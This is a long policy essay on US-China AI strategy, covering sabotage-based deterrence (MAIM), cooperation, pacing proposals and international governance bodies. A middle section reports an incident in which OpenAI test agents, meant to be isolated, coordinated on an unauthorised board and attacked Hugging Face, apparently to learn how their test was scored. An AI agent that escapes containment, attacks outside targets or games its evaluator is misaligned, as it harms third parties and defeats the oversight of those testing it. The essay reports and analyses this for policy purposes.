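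Parts of this strategy can conflict. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China could probably steal an advanced American model, which would help it keep up and give it less reason to attack. Better security at American laboratories would keep terrorists out, but if it also kept China out, China would lose its least violent way of closing the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja recognise a version of this problem, suggesting that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

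### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence has so far worked under fairly favourable conditions. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious red line, the point at which the other side will respond. Radar and satellites detect the missiles in time, the threat to retaliate is believable, and enough weapons survive the first strike to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI meets none of these conditions reliably.

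The red line is the hardest part of nuclear deterrence to apply to AI. A missile launch is a clear event, but a laboratory hands over its research to AI gradually. This invites salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the line. Yet Rendall and colleagues already see what are arguably the early stages of AI improving itself, given how much engineering AI coding agents now do, and no state has responded with an attack. Abecassis adds that a laboratory can approach automated research without aiming for it, because a model built to be a better programmer will probably be a better AI researcher too.

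Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has taken down the American power grid. This shows that a vague threat can be compatible with restraint, though rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A blackout is also a sudden event with an obvious victim. With gradual automation, Chinese officials would have to decide at what point the Americans had gone too far, and American officials would have to predict that decision.

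Detecting the danger in time is also difficult. Satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing, and future projects might be hidden or spread over many sites. Even developers have trouble predicting how good a new model will be at finding flaws in software, for example. Abecassis notes that developers can also make a finished model considerably more capable by training it further or giving it better tools, so an inspection at one stage may not reveal what the system can do later.

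How well MAIM works depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Abecassis warns that a recursion might run too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to act. But a slower recursion is also less likely to produce an overwhelming lead. MAIM works best if AI improves fast enough to frighten a rival into risking war but slowly enough for the rival to find out and intervene. AI may well develop at that pace, but no one has shown that it will.

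### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A threat is credible only if the other side believes that the state making it is able and willing to carry it out. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a determined rival, because developers save copies of their work and can return to an earlier one. He cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, where players act as governments, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going. He admits that this is a small sample, and the players faced no real losses.

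Delay may be too weak a penalty when the prize is so large. Suppose a government pursues superintelligence whenever

pG > C + D

where p is the chance that the project survives sabotage and succeeds, G is the value of success, C is the cost of trying, and D is any further punishment. Give G an invented value of 100 and C a value of 1. If sabotage cuts the chance of success from 50 percent to 5 percent, the expected gain is still 5, well above the cost. With no further punishment, sabotage would have to push the chance below 1 percent to stop the project. Otherwise the rival must threaten a punishment worth more than 4, which means attacking things other than the project.

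Strategists call the first method deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. Abecassis thinks MAIM would drift from denial towards punishment, which is usually more likely to escalate. He also argues that the arithmetic may underestimate deterrence, because governments are often averse to risk. A government that expected to lose an enormous investment might give up even if the average payoff favoured going ahead.

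Rehman and his colleagues similarly object that a government that stops its project out of fear of sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage took place, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping everyone. A determined government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might also switch to safer methods if its rival promised to attack only the riskiest ones. And if it refused all inspection and ignored every warning, other states would at least know what they were facing. These are real benefits, but they would only slow a race.

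China might also be unwilling to carry out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering such an attack on an American AI project might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy as evidence that vague threats work. But if the policy does deter cyberattacks, it would also help to deter the ones on which MAIM relies.

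Critics' objection based on the last condition, a means of retaliation that survives attack, is less successful. MAD requires a state to be able to strike back after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts first, before its rival's project is complete, so Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They say it does not depend on attribution (the victim's ability to tell who attacked it) either, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if the saboteur stays hidden.

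They are right that this separates MAIM from MAD, but China's ability to disrupt an American project still has to last until the moment of danger. By then, American AI might have found and closed the weaknesses that Chinese hackers were counting on. The escalation ladder also depends on warnings, and if American engineers mistake secret sabotage for an ordinary fault, they lose some work but receive no warning.

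### Preventive attack and the nuclear balance

MAIM assumes that leaders would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their country's existence. Their main reason would be that it could undo nuclear deterrence. James Fearon disputes this in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI will not allow a state to destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons at once or build a perfect defence against them. The defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker would also have to get an extremely complicated operation right the first time, because no one can rehearse it against a real enemy.

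If Fearon is right, a country far behind in AI could still prevent an invasion with its nuclear weapons, so it would have much less reason to risk war over a data centre. Its rival would also have less to gain from racing, so his argument weakens the case for both MAIM and American primacy. But he worries that AGI could put biological, chemical and radiological weapons within the reach of small groups, and help those groups turn societies against themselves. A reader who accepts all this might keep the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* and drop the threats of sabotage.

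But leaders act on what they believe. Mueller, in the same collection, points out that even if a disarming first strike were technically infeasible, one government's fear that the other was about to become capable of it could still cause a war. A president could not test by experiment whether Fearon is right. He would have to decide, possibly within days, on the advice of officials who disagreed.

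MAIM works only if both governments believe that a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is now a normal activity and firing missiles at data centres is not, and that MAIM would require this attitude to change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a successful campaign to persuade officials would also make preventive war easier to justify. If Fearon is right about the technology, the campaign would have created a new danger.

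Other writers would instead make attacks less attractive. Mueller describes three ways to do this, which are protecting AI facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival by being open about the work or sharing the technology. Wildeford and Delaney sketch an American policy that combines protection and the threat of retaliation with secrecy about the progress of American projects. The policy would preserve the chance of an outright American victory. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

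Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI ecosystem robust enough to ride out an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same period. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences and so kept themselves vulnerable, and they would like formal understandings that neither side will harden its AI projects against sabotage.

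Both lessons are historically sound. Stability in the Cold War came partly from weapons that an enemy could not destroy, such as submarines, and partly from cities that nobody could defend. Whether a data centre is more like a submarine or a city depends on what China fears most. If it mainly fears that a surprise attack will cripple its AI industry, resilience reassures it, just as submarines calmed fears of a disarming strike. If it mainly fears what American data centres will produce, making them harder to attack adds to its alarm. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify a further danger of hardening. Once projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which they think would be dangerously unstable.

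### Whether deterrence leads to agreement or depends on it

One advantage of MAIM, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, is that it does not have to wait for lengthy treaty negotiations, because governments already have spies and hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence is a natural path to cooperation, because governments will not let foreigners into their data centres without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage gives them one. It also gives them a way to enforce an agreement, since a state that found the other cheating could disable the offending project. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to get through some dangerous years until governments can build something more stable and easier to verify.

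There is some historical support for the idea that a balance of threats has to come before an agreement. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of the bomb. They also think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

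Abecassis considers the argument circular. China must know what is happening inside an American project before it can credibly threaten to attack it for crossing a red line. But it needs inspections to know this, and it is supposed to obtain those inspections by making the threat. China could instead threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, but that is blackmail, and states have good reason to resist it. Governments would also have to scrutinise anything they learned through such coercion.

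Spying reduces this circularity, because a government can learn enough from a well-placed informant to make a threat, then use the threat to bargain for better information. That may be enough for the minimal version of MAIM, in which each side watches and threatens the other, but not for the stable version. Governments cannot enforce limits on hardening by espionage alone, and Washington may accidentally cross a red line that Beijing has never discussed with it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. Nuclear vulnerability lasted for decades largely because neither superpower could escape it, but a government might escape vulnerability to AI sabotage by hiding and fortifying its projects. It would therefore need to accept limits on doing so while the threat of sabotage was still effective.

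In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Abecassis would keep the threats but move the red line to something a foreign government can observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of very large amounts of compute in data centres. A rival could then detect a violation long before it had to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous. Abecassis accepts that this earlier line would hold back useful AI as well as superintelligence. The United States would have to give up more than China because it has most of the world's large AI clusters.

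## The case for cooperation between rivals

Even the advocates of sabotage eventually want inspections and agreed limits, and they expect fear to bring them about. Advocates of cooperation think ordinary self-interest can do much to produce them. The classic statement of the theory, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), distinguishes cooperation from harmony. States in harmony want the same thing and have nothing to negotiate. States cooperate when their interests partly conflict and each changes its behaviour because the other does too. They can do this without being friends or trusting each other's good character.

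Axelrod found an example of cooperation between rivals in the trenches of the First World War. British and German units that faced each other for weeks often fired at predictable hours and left each other's ration parties alone. They were still enemies, but a unit that broke the arrangement could expect shells in return the same day.

On this theory, cooperation is easier when the players have common interests, expect to keep dealing with each other, and are few in number. Each also needs prompt and reliable information about what the others are doing, because players can't punish cheating they don't notice. The United States and China have few rivals at the frontier of AI, and they will have to deal with each other for decades. Information is the weak point, since a forbidden training run can look like a permitted one from outside.

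Axelrod and Keohane also thought cooperation was harder in military affairs than in trade, partly because a successful surprise attack can leave the victim unable to retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would also leave the other side unable to retaliate, and a government that expected to gain one would have little reason to worry about its reputation afterwards.

### Dangers that both countries face

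Loss of control is the clearest shared danger, because neither government gains anything from AI that nobody controls. An American system that escaped its developers' control could do as much harm in China as in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China's standards body, working with the country's internet regulator, has said that AI may go beyond human control and needs monitoring. But a government that doubts the danger will not make large concessions to reduce it.

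Misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals also threatens both countries, though the two governments' interests overlap only partly. Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value. Both governments want to keep AI that finds unknown software flaws away from criminal gangs, but neither is likely to give up such tools itself. They should therefore find it easier to agree on preventing AI from helping with biological weapons than on restricting its use in hacking.

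A less obvious danger is that one country will mistake the other's AI accident for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that people may be unable to tell an AI failure from a deliberate act. AI systems also act so fast that officials would have little time to find out which had happened.

### If the Hugging Face attack had hit China

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how such a mistake could happen. The company was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models for developers around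 the world. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of AI agents had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage. He was alarmed because the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

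The timing is the most important part of the incident for US-China relations. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

Suppose the agents had instead broken into a Chinese company that hosts AI models. Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of skilled, coordinated intruders who demanded no ransom, which looks more like the work of an intelligence service than a criminal gang. If they had traced the attack to OpenAI, they would have found a company with a US military contract. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of another Western laboratory, Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.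 Beijing would probably have inferred that Washington was behind the attack, or had at least allowed it.

If Beijing had then called Washington on 14 July, American officials would have sincerely denied everything, and OpenAI could not have corrected them because it did not yet know. A week later they would have had to withdraw the denial and give the true but absurd-sounding explanation that the intruders were trying to find out how their test was marked.

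One such episode would be unlikely to start a war, since governments tolerate a lot of hacking. The same mistake would be far more dangerous if it hit a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan. A hotline would help, but officials can share only what they know, so it would work much better if both governments required their companies to monitor their agents closely and report accidents within hours.

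### What limited cooperation would involve

Proposals for cooperation differ mainly in what each government would have to give up. Incident notification would require the least. Each government would have to admit embarrassing failures promptly, which would reveal a little to its rival about what its systems can do. The two governments agreed on a notification channel in September 2026. Xiao would add work on shared terms and exercises in which officials rehearse an AI failure that looks like an attack. A warning about an "autonomous" system is of limited use if the two sides mean different things by the word. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have already produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions.

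Exchanging testing methods requires somewhat more of both countries. Both already evaluate AI systems, and Werbach thinks they could work towards common standards. But a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain much of what a weapon-builder needs to know. It may also reveal which weaknesses a government has found in its own models or its rival's. The safest methods to share are general ones, such as ways to detect whether a model behaves better when humans are watching.

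Joint safety research would expose more know-how, some of which also improves products. Training on human feedback, for example, helps developers steer a model away from complying with harmful requests, but also makes the model more useful to customers. A government that shares such methods has to accept that its rival's industry may profit from them.

Scientists have begun cooperating without their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought leading Chinese and Western researchers together five times from October 2023, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks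 on its own, or mislead its designers about its ability to do these things. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to crossing the line on cyberattacks, and perhaps fell short only because the damage was small.

These red lines are not binding. China Focus acknowledges that such research rarely reaches American policymakers, and that Western scientists cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague is speaking independently. The meetings did continue after Washington turned against international AI governance in 2025, largely because private foundations fund such work and it needs no diplomatic agreement.

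Chinese advocates of limited cooperation tend to present it as a practical matter. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, calls it "functional rather than ideological" in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*. He expects competition to last and does not ask the two countries to share values, arguing only that neither can manage certain risks unless the other acts too. He would start by persuading the other nuclear states to join the American and Chinese pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control. This would require little sacrifice, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake.

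Sheng Zhonghua of the University of Hong Kong favours a "transactional" dialogue in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (2025). Each side would identify what it wants, bargain for it, and keep talking when relations were bad. Sheng thinks agreements can come before trust, as they did between Washington and Moscow. Xiao puts more weight on trust but would build it in the same way, through small practical steps.

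Werbach argues for cooperation from an American perspective. He writes that the Biden administration treated AI as a race that a country could lead but never finally win, while the Trump administration wants to win it. Under both, he still finds that the US and China have a common interest in the safety of frontier models. He also identifies four newer areas of common interest: open-weight models, testing standards, new forms of regulation, and governments' own use of AI, which he calls algorithmic governance. In this last area, he suggests that the two governments might share information between their police forces and resist international limits on tools such as facial recognition. Such cooperation could come at the expense of their own citizens.

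### Slowing down together

Limits on the pace of AI development would require rivals to give up much more, because they affect who is ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, a marked change from his 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies to develop AI quickly and negotiate from a position of superiority. As late as January 2026, he argued that democracies had to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. By June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described Anthropic's proposals to its rivals as a form of arms control.

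Amodei explained the change by saying that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he thought, models were good research subjects, so extra time would be valuable.

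His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, as some banks do with their regulators. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would begin with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on self-improving AI might follow.

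His view of China changed less than his view of speed. He still wanted to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and he argued that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make both sides readier to negotiate. He also hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. Even if the United States gave up its whole lead, it could delay by only about a year. Any further delay would require a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown, yet he feared a catastrophic swarm within a year.

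Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that China's commerce ministry said Amodei's essay showed once again that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while also wanting to hold the country back. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, but favoured working together "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci accepted that the export controls might be sound, but thought that leading with them and calling China a grave danger made the offer to negotiate harder to accept.

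In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei kept to this combination of talks and export controls and proposed that Congress legislate a speed limit on AI development. According to Freedom Bunker, a company that trained a more advanced model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

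If both countries adopted such a rule, each would give up its fastest route to better AI but could still compete to sell and use its existing systems. They would first have to agree on what counts as a more advanced model. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

Others want to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress in Washington responded by recommending that the government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to check compliance. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and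 colleagues from the same institute say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. If pacing became necessary, they would have companies move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, has proposed that governments agree in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and hold an international convention when that point is reached. A promise to meet later is easy to make, but a government that is ahead when the time comes will have more reason to break it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, also argues for coordination in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

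### Stopping, or building it together

A moratorium would require both countries to give up hope of reaching superintelligence first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes reaching a moratorium in stages. Countries would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They could later agree to a "Halt" on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers had good reason to think they could resume without risking catastrophe.

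Under the Off Switch, governments would accept intrusive monitoring but leave open whether to stop AI development. That makes it useful even to people who disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. A Halt is much harder to accept. The United States would give up its better chance of winning the race, and patients everywhere might wait longer for new medicines. A Halt would also become harder to enforce over time if chips got cheaper and training methods more efficient, because a secret project would need less compute. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

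The most demanding idea is an international monopoly on advanced AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single institution with the sole right to develop it. Member states would jointly support the institution, share the benefits and enforce a ban on such work everywhere else. Narrower AI systems would remain legal.

A consortium that included both the United States and China would remove the reason to race, since nobody could win. But both countries would have to put the most powerful technology in the world partly in a rival's hands, and a faction that captured the consortium would have no competitor to restrain it. The proposal sets aside whether this is politically feasible. Kreps and colleagues suggest an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications, arguing that traditional arms control suits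 AGI badly.

### Reassurance without an agreement

The United States could also try to calm China's fears on its own. Patell and Guest examine how it might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, even if it could. They call this strategy restraint and recommend that the United States consider it out of self-interest, because it could make a preventive Chinese attack less likely.

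A promise alone is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because a government planning to dominate China would make the same promise. A costly signal is more convincing if a government with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating it, but such a signal is hard to send when the prize is so large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace with China is worth 20 to any American government, but that an aggressive one would gain 100 from domination. If the signal is a sum paid in advance, an aggressive government will pay any amount that a peaceful one would, because it also needs to avoid a Chinese attack while it builds its AI. China therefore cannot tell from the payment which kind of government it faces.

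A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word would work better, but in this example it would have to exceed 80. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to America's reputation would be enough. Voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won, and a country that dominated the world would need other countries' good opinion less. Patell and Guest see more promise in placing assets in escrow that the United States would lose if it broke its commitment. But if AI made the country vastly richer, losing a sum that looks enormous today might later seem trivial.

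American intentions could change as well. A president who sincerely promised restraint might leave office before the technology arrived, or might find domination more attractive once the US had overwhelming power. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can help by giving Beijing fresh evidence of what Washington wants.

A stronger method is to make aggression impossible. Developers could train American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help attack them, or build limits into the chips that run them. But nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who holds its weights can often undo the training cheaply. China would also need to know that no secret model existed elsewhere. Even if a system obeyed its restrictions and looked harmless, its ordinary scientific research could still lead to new weapons.

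Patell and Guest conclude that such measures would probably fail if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Chinese leaders are unlikely to be certain of either, so several modest measures together might persuade them that war was the greater risk. The reassurance would only have to last until China caught up or found another source of security.

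By this standard, Anthropic's six-week delay is a weak signal to China. It was costly for the company, but Beijing can learn little from it about what an American president would do with superintelligence.

### Leaks, cheating and catching up

Critics object that cooperation would give China American capabilities. The risk depends on what the two sides share. News of an accident reveals little, but an inspector who can confirm that a training run obeys a speed limit may also learn how the developers made it efficient. China Focus argues, however, that Americans should regard expert dialogues with China as "intelligence, not concession", because the dialogues show them how Chinese thinking on AI is changing. American laboratories also face larger leaks, including theft of their models, which refusing to discuss safety tests would not prevent.

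The objection that China would cheat has a basis in history. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking, and American officials later accused China of breaking that promise. Chinese officials can answer that the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, even though inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

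Cheating matters more when the honest side has more to lose. If China concealed an AI accident, the United States would be no worse off than without a notification agreement, but if China secretly broke a moratorium, the United States might permanently lose its lead. Small steps such as accident notification can therefore begin with little verification, while larger ones such as a moratorium have to wait until each side can detect cheating early enough to respond.

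Finally, China might use talks as cover while it catches up. Opponents of a slowdown fear this most. Leavy (2026) calls Amodei's plan a gift to China in the title of his article, and Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. This is a weak objection to incident notification or exchanges of testing methods, since American companies could keep working as fast as before.

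The objection is stronger against a speed limit. If a waiting period applied only to models that advanced the world frontier, it would slow only the leader, and the follower could close the gap. A rule for every model above a fixed level of capability would be fairer, but Chinese companies would still gain ground until they reached that level. Amodei proposes keeping the export controls in place throughout. This may reassure Americans who suspect a Chinese trick, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that the United States is tricking them.

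## Competing proposals for an international AI order

An agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow AI research would affect every country that buys AI or could be harmed by it, and nearly all of them would have had no say. Their governments already have three proposals for wider rules to consider, and they can join more than one. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a forum open to all its members. China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The United States rejects global regulation and offers its partners American technology, under rules that each government sets for itself.

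In early December 2026 the designs compare as follows:

| | UN panel and Global Dialogue | WAICO | US-led arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | All UN members; 40 experts on the panel | 38 founding signatories | Partners that Washington accepts |
| Voting | One vote per country in the General Assembly; the Dialogue works by consultation | Unclear | No common vote |
| Powers | To advise and convene | To coordinate standards and training | US control over exports of American technology |
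| Funding | Members' dues and donations | Unclear; China is the host | Companies, their customers and US government credit |
| Status | Both at work | Treaty signed; preparing to operate | At work |

Only the American proposal has much coercive power, because the US government can refuse to let a country buy advanced chips. The UN bodies cannot compel anyone to act, and nothing announced about WAICO suggests that it can either.

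### What the UN bodies have done

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Both rich and poor countries welcomed them, according to *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (Pan, 2025), a dispatch for China's state news agency. Iraq, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries, said that these countries must take a full part in shaping AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, expected the new bodies to help countries build their own expertise. But the United States strongly objected when the Assembly voted overwhelmingly in February 2026 to approve the panel's 40 members, according to *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (LexisNexis, 2026).

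The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report's central warning was that by the time the evidence about AI's dangers is clear, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel also found more than 40 existing governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, but that they were inconsistent and hardly anyone had tested whether they worked.

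Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The co-chairs' summary, published in September, recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. They must also hold consultations among governments to agree on which areas of AI governance matter most, in time for a UN review that September.

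In fifteen months, the UN has published one preliminary report and some short briefs, held a two-day meeting, and produced a summary of disagreements. This pace is slow compared with AI development, but not unusually slow for the UN. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, issued its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. The AI panel's first full assessment is due in 2027.

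The climate panel also shows what could go wrong. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need scientific advice that takes account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence. A panel that fails to balance these needs loses its authority. The AI panel could help the United States and China most by providing findings on loss of control that neither country wrote. It will do this badly if Washington continues to treat it as illegitimate.

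McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN could deepen the dependence it warns about. The panel warned that a few firms in a few countries control most of the computing power, data and talent behind AI. It also recommended spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, which will need private investment to build the infrastructure. McNeil thinks much of that investment will come from the same firms. His point is fair, but a country that turns the investment down may go without AI in its hospitals and schools. It needs a choice of suppliers, and China has been quick to offer an alternative.

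### From China's 2023 initiative to WAICO

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was a statement of principles that affirmed all countries' equal right to develop AI, called for a larger voice for developing countries, and opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed WAICO and released an action plan that covered shared infrastructure, open-source software and technical standards and endorsed the new UN bodies. Xi raised the WAICO proposal himself at that autumn's APEC summit in South Korea, which Trump left before the leaders met. According to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, he said the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community".

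Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No member of the European Union or the G7 signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total has since reached 38.

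The organisation has hardly begun work. WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational in November, when China became the first signatory to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A Russian decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The same article says the agreement itself took effect that day, but the date may apply only to the decree.

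WAICO's planned functions are modest but could matter commercially. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, an association of mostly former Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. If members adopted a standard for medical AI that Chinese products already met, a hospital in Laos could buy a Chinese system with no further checks, while an American company would have to redesign its own or stay out. The Business Times similarly argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority.

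Observers disagree about whether WAICO competes with the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an effort to shape global governance outside the UN system. The founding agreement invokes the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Both descriptions can be true because WAICO has its own treaty and members, so its founders can defer to the UN in principle and still do the practical work elsewhere.

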